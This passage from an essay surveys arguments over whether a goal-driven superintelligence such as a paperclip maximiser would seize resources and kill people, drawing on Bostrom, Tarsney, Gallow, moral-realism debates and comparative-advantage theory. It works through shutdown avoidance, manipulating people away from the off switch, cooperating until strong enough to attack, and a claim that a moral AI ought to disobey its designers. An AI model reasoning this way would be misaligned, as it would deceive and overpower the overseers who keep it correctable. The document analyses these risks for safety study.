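Bostrom describes the danger to people in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." The human body contains a few grams of iron, enough for a handful of paperclips. A machine with advanced technology might find a use for the carbon and other elements too, but people also occupy land, eat crops and burn fuel, all of which a paperclip maximiser could use. It could starve a town without touching anyone, by covering the fields with factories. The townspeople would then try to switch it off, which would give it a second reason to get rid of them.

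In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to address the hope that an AI with no interest in people would leave them alone. Their agent acts in a universe divided into regions. It scores each region by the state the region ends up in and tries to maximise the total. Its actions in a region may use up or produce resources. The agent is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens.

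"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" uses the term "cheap lunch" for a series of actions that may need some resources at the start but yields more than it uses. The paper's example is solar panels. Suppose covering a town's fields with panels takes 100 units of energy, and the panels return 300. An agent that is indifferent to the town gains 200 units to use elsewhere. Extra resources never reduce what the agent can do, so a cheap lunch in a region it is indifferent to cannot lower its total utility, and will raise it if the best plan for some other region needs the energy. The agent leaves people alone only if it values the state of their region for its own sake, and the paper's worked example suggests that even this may not be enough.

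Much depends on how many resources the machine must use to take what it wants. The model has only one agent, and people appear in it as part of a region's state. If the townspeople fought back and the panels took 400 units as a result, the machine would leave the fields alone. It would also trade with the town for as long as trade gained it more than force. The model does show that indifference offers people no protection, and that their safety depends on how many resources it takes to seize their things.

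### Exactly 32 paperclips

Giving the machine a smaller goal may not stop it from gathering resources. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make only 32 paperclips. After making them, it still cannot be completely sure that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. It can use extra resources to check for mistakes and correct them, then run more tests. Each batch of tests is worth less than the last, but if nothing else would serve its goal better, the machine will keep testing and gathering resources for more tests.

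Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine scores 1 if there are exactly 32 good paperclips and 0 otherwise. It begins with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having made a mistake, and each round of checks removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The first round adds 0.0009 to its expected score and the second adds 0.00009. The tenth adds less than a trillionth, but that is still a gain, so the machine keeps checking. If each round also subtracted one millionth of a point from its score, it would stop after three.

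The example therefore works only if, as Bostrom states, there is "no relevant cost to the agent". As with the factory by the river, a loss counts only if it lowers the agent's own score. With some goals, gathering resources itself lowers that score. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for it because that would delay the delivery. Bostrom could still ask what this AI does after the delivery, when it no longer needs to hurry and can start checking the milk.

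Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments of this kind need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. In Bostrom's wording, anything that raises the chance of success promotes the goal. In the example of the 32 paperclips, even going from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent counts, whereas an agent that treated both figures as good enough would stop at 99.99.

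### Useful to have, likely to pursue

Bostrom infers that because certain things would help with most goals, agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow rejects this inference. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve all sorts of goals, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt might fail and would take time that Gallow values more than the money.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that a catastrophe depends on how far agents would go to get what they want. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to survival. Staying switched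 on may help an agent achieve one of its goals without serving its goals as a whole.

This objection does not weaken the thought experiment, because a paperclip maximiser has no other goals, but it does count against treating the maximiser as a model of AI in general. Thorstad notes that an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, meaning it would have a goal people would not want it to have. That AI would have no reason to overthrow anyone. It would become dangerous only if it gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or wanted something else so strongly that a feasible amount of it would outweigh that loss.

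Thorstad doubts that systems trained on vast amounts of human writing will have such extreme goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This response is evidence that the model can recognise what is wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence about what would motivate a more powerful system, because a paperclip maximiser could give the same answer.

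### What follows if nobody knows the goal

The philosopher Christian Tarsney asks how much one can predict about an agent without knowing what it wants. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. It maximises expected utility and is certain that it will keep doing so with the same utilities. Tarsney draws those utilities at random, under conditions meant to express complete ignorance of what the agent wants: no outcome is favoured in advance, no assignment of utilities is ruled out, and the agent is almost certain to care about some outcomes more than others.

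Tarsney measures power by the range of "lotteries" an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, the random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent could do at least slightly better whatever it wanted, it chooses the larger range with probability 1. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the larger range.

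Survival roughly fits this pattern. A destroyed agent is left with a single lottery over outcomes, determined by what happens without it. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, it loses no options by surviving and usually gains some. Money, energy and computing power fit less well, because we have to idealise more to suppose that they help with every possible goal.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. For such choices, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. An example with four outcomes shows why. Position A lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others.

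| Agent | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 | A |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 | B |

Without knowing which kind of agent it is, nobody can say which position it will find more useful.

This matters less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Most expected-utility maximisers would be tempted to seek such power, unless they already had very good prospects or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. When many agents have comparable power, seeking more is risky and may rule out other things an agent wants, such as a quiet private life, and Tarsney's theorems then predict little. The theorems also leave open whether an agent that gains power takes it from someone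 else. For example, if friends order a pizza and each would agree to any request, each has complete power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and refuse to give way.

Gallow had already reached a more sceptical answer using a different probability distribution over goals. Gallow's imaginary superintelligence, Sia, has desires about complete ways the world could turn out. Gallow assumes that every world has the same expected appeal to Sia, that Sia is equally likely to like a world more or less than expected, and that how much Sia likes one world is no guide to how much it likes another. In a one-off choice between any two actions, such as staying on or shutting down, Sia's desires are then equally likely to favour either.

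The two results differ partly because Gallow lets the agent care about its actions as well as their outcomes. A world where Sia stays on and does nothing then differs from one where Sia shuts down, and Sia might prefer either. Tarsney treats these two worlds as the same when arguing for survival.

When one choice leads to others, Gallow does find some biases. If Sia can take a prize today or wait to see nine more, one a day, there is only a one in ten chance that today's prize is its favourite, so Sia will probably wait. Sia is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them in many simple cases, and somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. These biases don't amount to a general bias towards survival or resources. For example, suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette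 leads to more choices, so a Sia with random desires is biased towards playing. Gallow adds that one choice can be more likely than another and still be very unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either.

Neither way of assigning probabilities to an AI's possible goals is obviously right. On Gallow's assumptions, learning that an AI highly values a world with a million paperclips tells us nothing about how much it would value the same world with one more. That doesn't hold for an AI that ranks worlds by how many of something they contain, as the paperclip maximiser does. But developers don't choose an AI's goals at random either, and Tarsney allows that real systems may predictably have values that make them averse to seeking power.

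### An incentive without a prediction

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, answers Gallow with an argument that does not depend on a probability distribution over goals. If a machine must keep running for some time to achieve its goal, and people have the power to stop it before it finishes, the chance that they will do so lowers how much of the goal it can expect to achieve. Other things being equal, it could expect to achieve more if people were less likely to use that power.

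The argument holds only if the machine treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected. If it thinks people might stop it because it has misunderstood its goal or is pursuing that goal badly, it has a reason to let them. A goal of human welfare would rule out killing everyone, but Clark argues that the machine could still influence people so that they never use the off switch.

Clark concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". What the machine does about the incentive depends on how many paperclips it expects to lose under each option. For example, a machine might expect to make 1,000,000 paperclips if nobody interferes, but face a 10 per cent chance that people will shut it down halfway. If it does nothing about that risk, its expected loss is 50,000 paperclips. If it attacks, it has a 20 per cent chance of failing and making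 none, an expected loss of 200,000. If it answers people's questions politely, it gives up time in which it could have made 5,000 paperclips but cuts the chance of a shutdown to 1 per cent. Its total expected loss is then 10,000, so it answers the questions.

### What a catastrophe requires

For the machine to destroy humanity, the arguments need several conditions to hold together:

- Its goals are wide-ranging and give people little or no weight. Even a goal as small as 32 paperclips can have wide-ranging effects if gathering resources costs the machine nothing. A concern for people like Thorstad's could be enough to stop it.
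- It plans over a long period. A fleet of space probes is no use to an agent that wants milk this afternoon, and Bostrom notes that an agent that heavily discounts future gains has little reason to invest in new technology.
- It has great power. Bostrom's argument for unlimited expansion is about a "singleton", a superintelligence with no serious rivals. An agent with poorer technology may find that more resources are not worth the cost, and one that arrives late may find that others have taken them.
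- It has no cheaper way to be safe from people, such as obeying them, influencing them or making itself indispensable. A machine that also wants their land and energy might destroy them even if they posed no threat, as long as taking these things paid for itself.

These conditions can change while the machine's goal stays the same. In the invented case, the machine is polite because an attack would fail one time in five. If it became powerful enough to cut the chance of failure to below 1 per cent, attacking would yield more paperclips than answering questions. Bostrom warns that an AI that had cooperated only because doing so served its goal "would instantly take a sinister turn" in this position. The people it talked to could not have predicted this from its long record of politeness.

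## The view that enough intelligence brings moral concern

The machine in the last example answers people's questions politely only because attacking them would leave it with fewer paperclips. If it came to care about them as it grew more intelligent, it would have no reason to turn on them when it grew stronger. Some philosophers and essayists expect something like this, because they think a mind far better than ours at every other kind of reasoning would also be better at moral reasoning, and would lose interest in paperclips once it understood what is worth having.

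The idea is much older than AI. As Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, point out, Socrates held that virtue is a form of knowledge, so that nobody does wrong knowingly, and Kant based moral agency on rationality. The essayist Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, turned the idea against the paperclip maximiser in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023). His argument has three premises:

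- Some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or believes. Philosophers call this view moral realism.
- A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover these moral truths.
- A mind that grasped them would be moved by them, strongly enough to give up a goal that conflicted with them.

If all three are true, a superintelligence would realise that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) calls a very similar combination of views the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute every part of it.

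Adelstein starts from Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom used the example to show that someone can plan brilliantly around a strange preference. Adelstein thinks that if the man were fully rational, he would notice that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would start to care about pain on Tuesdays. Adelstein thinks a mind millions of times more intelligent than any human would also notice that paperclips are not worth making for their own sake.

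Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often reply that we can easily imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. Adelstein answers that we can also imagine a mind that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it believes to be false, and that a few very clever creationists come close. Yet nobody expects a superintelligence to deny evolution, because it could apply its general reasoning to the evidence. Adelstein therefore disputes the likelihood claim, that somebody will probably build a paperclip maximiser, more than the claim that one could exist.

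He opens the essay by quoting the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that anyone who accepts the thesis in practice "can't regard education, knowledge, and enlightenment as instruments for moral betterment". Aaronson grants that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, just as there are brilliant people who care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far. He accepts at most a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", on which the axes of intelligence and goals meet at less than a right angle, so that moving along one tends to shift the position on the other. He also finds it odd that the machine would master moral philosophy in order to deceive people but never use it to question its own goal.

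### Whether there are moral truths to find

Moral realism is a respectable view. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists, the philosophers who study what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while about 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. Adelstein puts the probability that moral realism is true at 85 per cent.

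If moral realism is false, a machine has no moral truths to discover, however intelligent it is. One critic, in the LessWrong discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, describes moral reasoning as weighing some of our desires against others. If someone tells you that it is ethical to buy bananas and paint them purple, you will ask why, and keep asking until the answer appeals to something you already find desirable. On this view, a paperclip maximiser that asked why it should do something could accept only an answer that came down to making paperclips.

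Adelstein tries to raise his 85 per cent with a wager. If realism is false, he says, nothing matters, so we lose nothing by acting as if it were true. He gives this reasoning an even chance of working and adds half of the remaining 15 per cent to reach 92.5 per cent. The wager may be good advice for people, but it cannot help predict what the machine will do, because if there are no moral truths, the machine will not find any. A commenter on the essay also rejects the step from "realism is false" to "nothing matters", since someone who thinks that morality comes from human minds can still want humanity to survive.

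Some philosophers have tried to derive morality from consistency alone. Myers and Everett mention Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency, which holds that agents contradict themselves unless they respect the rights that others have simply as agents. Roughly, anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being, so they must claim a right to both, and they cannot consistently deny that right to others with the same need. A paperclip maximiser can avoid the contradiction by never claiming a right. It needs to stay switched on and will act to ensure that it does, but it need not think that anyone ought to let it.

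### Whether intelligence would be enough to find them

Adelstein is about 50 per cent confident in the orthogonality thesis, so most of his doubt about his own argument must concern the two premises other than realism. If realism is 85 per cent likely to be true, a chance of only about 59 per cent that both other premises are true, given realism, would produce that figure.

He gives several reasons to think that a superintelligence would discover moral truths. It would know calculus and that there cannot be a married bachelor, although neither is a truth about physical things. Evolution shaped people to have children, but it also gave them a general ability to reason, which they used to work out that it is irrational not to care what happens to them on future Tuesdays. He also thinks that GPT-4, the current language model when he wrote, discussed morality as coherently as any other subject.

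The comparisons with evolution and calculus leave out how a machine would notice a mistake. A maximiser that denied evolution would wrongly predict how the bacteria in its cooling water would respond to years of disinfectant, and one that got its calculus wrong would build factories that collapsed. Either error would leave it with fewer paperclips. Now suppose a maximiser knows everything about what causes pain, what people do to avoid it and what they say about it, but has no view on whether pain is bad. It would make the same predictions as a maximiser that believed pain was bad. Nothing in its work would force it to discover that pain is bad, though it might do so anyway, since intelligent minds also discover truths they have no use for, as pure mathematicians do.

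Another commenter on the essay compares morality with geometry. For centuries people took Euclid's assumption about parallel lines to be self-evident, until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. A mind that began with different moral assumptions might likewise reach a coherent morality that people would find appalling. If moral realism is true, at most one of the conflicting moralities is correct, but the machine could not work out which from consistency alone.

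Bostrom's reply, that an agent could plan very well while lacking whatever faculty moral insight requires, also bears on this premise. *The Domain of Orthogonality* splits this reply into two claims. The first is that an agent might lack something that full rationality requires, as Parfit's man arguably does. An agent that lacks only this may discover the moral truths and still fail to respond as a fully rational agent would. The second is that an agent might lack something needed to fully comprehend the moral facts, in which case it never discovers the moral truths in the relevant sense.

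The ability to feel is one candidate for the missing faculty. A machine with no feelings might never learn what is good about pleasure. Adelstein thinks that such a machine would try to acquire feelings, just as people would want to try an experience called "shmeasure" if many aliens assured them that it was good. But people would try it because they already want good experiences, whereas a paperclip maximiser would try it only if it expected to get more paperclips as a result.

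### Knowing what is right without caring

Even if the machine works out that destroying the town by the river would be wrong, the argument succeeds only if this knowledge changes what the machine does. Dung denies that it must. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning, so a superintelligence could write excellent ethics papers without wanting to act on their conclusions. It could also reconsider its goal, but goal preservation would usually give it a reason to keep the one it has.

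*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Even if that is right, an agent free to drop its goal has no special reason to replace it with a moral one. One of the paper's authors agreed in an online discussion that a pure egoist might want to stay a pure egoist even if moral realism is true.

A moral realist can appeal to moral internalism to argue that moral knowledge changes conduct. Internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right necessarily has some motivation to do it. In the survey that Dung cites, about 41 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45 per cent rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it. The argument needs both realism and internalism, and Dung notes that realists are probably more likely than others to reject internalism. Based on the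 published percentages, the share of metaethicists who hold both views could be anywhere from about 7 to about 41 per cent.

"Some motivation" may also be too little, since a stronger desire for paperclips could override it. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* presents a six-step version of the argument and offers two ways to defend this link. The first is that, for an ideally rational agent, judging something to be wrong gives a decisive reason not to pursue it. This would stop the maximiser, but only if the machine is ideally rational in a sense that goes beyond planning. The second is that a sufficiently rational agent gets some motivation from the judgement, though other motives can outweigh it. This is easier to believe, but the post concedes that it does not guarantee that even a perfectly rational agent will be moral.

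Dung grants the strong version of internalism for the sake of argument and still rejects the conclusion. An amoralist understands moral theory perfectly and gives excellent ethical advice but feels no pull to follow it. Strong internalists can allow that someone might behave this way, but they say that such a person only uses moral words as other people do, without really judging that anything is wrong. A superintelligence could therefore say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Dung finds no comfort in internalism here, because it would imply only that the statement was not a sincere moral judgement.

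If grasping a moral truth requires being motivated by it, then anyone who grasps one is motivated by definition. But this definition makes it much harder to show that intelligence is enough to grasp moral truths, because a mind could answer every question in ethics correctly and still lack the motivation.

Adelstein's more practical answer is that developers train an AI rather than writing a fixed desire for paperclips into it, so it may have no built-in desire strong enough to resist what it learns. People have overcome evolved instincts, including some kinds of disgust, by reflecting on them, and Adelstein thinks a machine could do the same. But people who do this usually have another motive to draw on, such as sympathy for the person who disgusts them, and a machine with a single final goal does not.

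Dung gives two reasons why a superintelligence might not revise its final goals, even though people seem to revise theirs. The first is that if only basic drives count as final goals, people do not revise theirs either, because nobody reasons their way out of needing food and oxygen. This definition is strained, since it leaves out most of what people say they live for. The second is that in reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a score that its developers specify, and it can become extremely good at maximising a pointless one. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to move in endless circles collecting points. Dung leaves open whether developers could train the broad abilities of a superintelligence with just any score.

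### What the moral truths might require

Even if all three premises are true, people are safe only if the moral truths favour keeping them alive. Häggström recalls that Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* considers what would follow if the correct morality were simply to maximise pleasure. A machine that obeyed it would turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the machine's moral concern would lead it to kill everyone. Bostrom suggested that designers who could choose the machine's values might compromise by having it convert almost the whole accessible universe but leave the Milky Way for people and other animals.

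Adelstein accepts the consequence. He writes that if killing us would be objectively good, it should happen, and if it would be wrong, the machine will not do it. This is consistent, but it does not settle whether the townspeople would survive, which is what they are asking. On this view, they would survive only if the correct theory of ethics permits it.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow objective values whatever its designers want, and will have a duty to disobey any instructions that conflict with them. *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics* (2025) reports that the economist Scott Sumner sees an advantage in this. He expects that an AI built by Nazis would feel more empathy for Jews if they failed to align it with their own values than if they succeeded.

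Adelstein's essay puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8 per cent, and he says that his view depends on philosophical assumptions too controversial to justify complacency. Forethought, a research organisation where he was a visiting scholar, later interviewed him about handing major decisions to AI, which he favours. Forethought's list of topics for the interview includes "Why smart AIs won't necessarily converge on good values", and in the interview he argued for building AIs that people can trust to do moral philosophy.

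### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, do not assume that a superintelligence would be good, but they still reject the argument that it could end humanity. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true on its own, but that "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion does not follow.

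Müller and Cannon say that people who argue AI will escape control mean general intelligence, the kind that lets humans handle almost any subject, including ethics. The orthogonality thesis needs only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. They then try each meaning in both premises. If the machine has general intelligence, it can reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, so it is not obvious that it could have just any goal. If it has only instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see how it would escape control. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human and poses no threat, because it has no information about anything except the board.

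To become dangerous, a Go program would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare this with the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They imagine a much more powerful AlphaGo that works out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a system that can think of that could not also think that it is better to keep a promise than to break one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

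Häggström replies that the machine can think of these things. A thought may be open to a machine in the sense that the machine can consider it, or in the stronger sense that the machine will conclude it is true. More intelligence can make a false thought less open in the stronger sense. For example, a cleverer machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the Go program concludes that keeping promises is "better" depends on what "better" means. If it means "more likely to win at Go", the claim is false, all else being equal. If it means "involves fewer violations of the Ten Commandments", the program may well accept the claim and still act no differently, because its only goal is to win at Go.

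Much of the disagreement comes from different readings of the thesis. In the discussion under Cannon's post about the paper, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, one of the paper's two authors wrote that they interpret the thesis to mean an agent cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A critic replied that agents can consider whatever they like, and that the thesis means only that they need not be moved by it. Bostrom's definition supports the critic, since it refers to final goals and not thoughts. Another commenter, a convinced moral realist, readily accepted the thesis for the same reason.

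The example of the general is also too weak to support Müller and Cannon's argument. A general who gives up a battle to win the war changes an instrumental goal to serve a goal that stays the same. A paperclip maximiser could repeatedly rethink its methods in this way without asking whether it should want paperclips.

If a paperclip maximiser compared its goal with others, its only standard would be the number of paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to make paperclips. He admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. That assumption would be false if moral truths motivated every intelligent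 mind.

Reasoning about goals therefore forces a change only in a mind that already has something to reason with, such as a second goal that conflicts with the first, or a wish to do whatever turns out to be worthwhile. People have both, which is why they change their minds about what to live for. Designers could try to give a machine the same ability. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) proposes treating skill at judging which goals are worth pursuing as part of intelligence, so that researchers would aim to build agents that can dissent from the goals people give them. That would be a design choice, and a clever machine built differently might never develop the ability.

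Reflection might also lead different minds to different goals. Häggström relays Stuart Armstrong's suggestion of picturing an AI's goal as a point that moves as the AI reflects. The point could stop almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if moral truths motivate every intelligent mind. There might also be a moderate number of stopping places, or the point might never stop. A participant in the discussion of Cannon's post imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent. Neither has to switch allegiance, because each one's loyalty came from history rather than from an argument that better reasoning could overturn.

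Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny that such a machine would be a superintelligence in the full sense, but they do not conclude that AI is safe.

### Whether more intelligent people behave better

Humans are the only minds whose moral conduct anyone has studied at length, so both sides appeal to them. Aaronson calls the Second World War a "civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis". The Allies had Leo Szilard, John von Neumann, Alan Turing and many other scientists who built weapons and broke codes. In Aaronson's view they also had all the philosophers who wrote clearly, while the academics who became Nazis were mostly mediocrities, with exceptions such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg. He thinks the more moral side won partly because it attracted more intelligent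 people. But the Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union, and several of the scientists he names were of Jewish descent and had reason to flee Nazi persecution whatever their moral insight.

Studies of ordinary people do find some links between intelligence and signs of moral concern. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* reviews research which found that people with greater verbal ability are more likely to give to charity and give more, even after allowing for income, wealth, education, health and personality. It also reviews an analysis of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at several colleges. In any single round of this two-player game, each player does better by cheating, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. Students cooperated about 5 to 8 per cent more for every 100-point increase in their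 college's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test.

The charity finding is better evidence of moral concern than cooperation in repeated games, because a donor usually gets little in return. In a repeated game, the other player can punish cheating in later rounds, so a clever and completely selfish player also has reason to cooperate, and a paperclip maximiser might do very well.

Skill at moral reasoning is also only loosely connected with acting well. *How Can Prosocial Behavior Be Motivated?* describes mixed results, including studies in which people's level of moral judgement explained only 10 per cent of the variation in their moral conduct. Skill at understanding feelings may not make much difference either. Babić Čikeš and Tomašić Humer (2023), in *Ability and Trait Emotional Intelligence*, gave 331 university students two tests of emotional intelligence and asked them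 to rate their own emotional abilities and how much they helped others. Helping correlated with the students' self-rated emotional abilities but not with their test scores. Students who think well of themselves may have rated themselves highly on both.

A commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* tried a rougher check, using a website whose AI model predicts how people's answers to different questions correlate. The model predicted no meaningful positive correlation between scores on the ACT, another admissions test, and statements about doing good. The predictions are about self-reports, mostly from people in the United States, so they are weak evidence of how people behave.

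*Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* uses a theoretical model to suggest how the positive findings could arise without intelligence creating any concern. In the model, better thinking increases the resources a person can spend on others, provided the person already has some motivation to help. For example, a doctor who spends a tenth of her time treating people for free will do more good if she becomes more skilled, but a doctor who spends no time on it will not.

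Nearly everyone in these studies began with some concern for others, because humans evolved in groups and grew up among people who looked after them. The studies therefore cannot show whether intelligence can create concern where there was none or only affects concern that already exists. Myers and Everett similarly argue that our evolutionary history may give us reason to expect intelligence and morality to go together in people, but that an AI does not share that history. Sumner also expects greater intelligence to bring better ethics, and *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* suggests that one could extend the trend back to the single cells that first joined to form larger organisms. Those cells cooperated without any intelligence, so the trend is a poor guide to what intelligence does.

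Psychopaths count against the idea that intelligence always brings moral concern, since they have little concern for others and some of them are very intelligent. Adelstein replies that most people suffer from weakness of will, which a fully rational machine would not have, and that even clever psychopaths care about their own suffering. As Dung reports, the philosopher Peter Railton points to evidence that psychopaths also have cognitive deficits, and suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, a machine without any moral sensitivity might be worse at solving problems in general. But a single fault peculiar to human brains could also explain the deficits by damaging both abilities, and a machine with a different design might not have that fault.

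## The view that people would be useful to keep as partners or company

On this view, a paperclip maximiser that never comes to care about anyone might still have reason to leave people alive, because doing so could help it make more paperclips. People could work for it, check its plans or help it recover from a disaster. It might also expect other powerful minds to judge it by how it treats people. Any companionship would be a means to more paperclips. Whether it could come to value people's company for its own sake is a separate question.

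### What people could offer

Of the reasons an AI might keep people, trade has the most developed theory behind it. Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other things to make it than its partner would. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20.

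Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply the idea to an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It can maintain its own computers better than any person can, but the computing power it uses to steer repair robots can't be used to find primes. It would do better to hire people to maintain the machines and pay them with something it can easily produce, such as the formula for a vaccine. Because there are infinitely many primes, it always has a better use for its chips than repairs. As it gets better at finding primes, it gives up more of them by doing its own repairs, so it has more reason to hire people.

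People could also be worth keeping for what they know. Billions of them have led different lives, and an AI cannot tell which of their experiences will be relevant to future problems. They might also catch the AI's errors. A copy of the AI would miss the same ones, but human minds have a different origin and probably make different mistakes. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of the AI's plans has a serious flaw that neither it nor its copies can see, that each flaw means a billion fewer paperclips, and that human reviewers would spot half of these flaws. Human review would then save an average of 500,000 paperclips per plan.

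Because people differ from the AI, they are also useful when a plan fails. A solar storm that wrecked the AI's electronics might leave people unharmed, and they could repair the power stations and switch it back on. Killing people is also hard to undo. If the AI later found that it needed them, it might have no way to get them back, whereas an AI that kept them could still get rid of them if it found no use for them.

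### Trading and taking

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 10 paperclips or 10 wires, and a person can make 1 paperclip or 2 wires. The AI needs 2 wires an hour for its machines. If it makes them itself, it has time to make only 8 paperclips. If the person makes them and trades them for 1.5 paperclips, the AI ends the hour with 8.5 paperclips instead of 8, and the person ends it with 1.5 instead of 1.

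Now suppose that the AI could make 5 more paperclips an hour by taking the land, food and energy that sustain the person. Trading with the person gains it 0.5 an hour, so taking these resources is better by 4.5 an hour. If the AI would lose 5,000 paperclips once to weapons and repairs, taking overtakes trading after about 1,111 hours, or 46 days. The totals for taking in this table include that loss.

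| What the AI does | Paperclips an hour | Total after 1,000 hours | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 8 | 8,000 | 70,080 |
| Trades | 8.5 | 8,500 | 74,460 |
| Takes the resources | 13 | 8,000 | 108,880 |

The example illustrates the main reply to these arguments. A policy that is kind to people may well yield paperclips, and trading with them does yield more than leaving them alone. But the AI is looking for the policy that yields the most paperclips, so it has no reason to stop searching when it finds one that people would like. The theory of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and it assumes that both parties will go on existing and keep what they own.

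People easily make this mistake because they often argue for what they want in this way. An employee who asks for a raise tells the boss how much a contented worker would do for the company, but not what else the company could buy with the money. The hamburger example has a similar omission. The AI saves 10 joules by buying the cat video, but the person uses 10,000 joules to make it, which is enough energy for the AI to make 500.

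*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people are unlikely to be replaced as working horses were, because people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and can specialise. It accepts that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that the work will pay enough for them to eat. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out that the theory also doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains. In the worked example, the person gains from any price above 1 paperclip for the two wires and the AI gains from any price below 2, so an AI that could set the price would pay barely more than 1.

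The same reply applies to advice and rescue. If the AI wants minds that make different mistakes from its own, it can design many kinds and test them in more situations than people have ever faced. It could also copy what it needs from people first. *Against Coercion* mentions a worry among safety researchers that a superintelligence might replace civilisation with a digital copy, which would give it anything it could need from humanity without the risk of keeping people alive or the resources they would use. To protect itself against a solar storm, it could bury shielded machines or put them on other planets.

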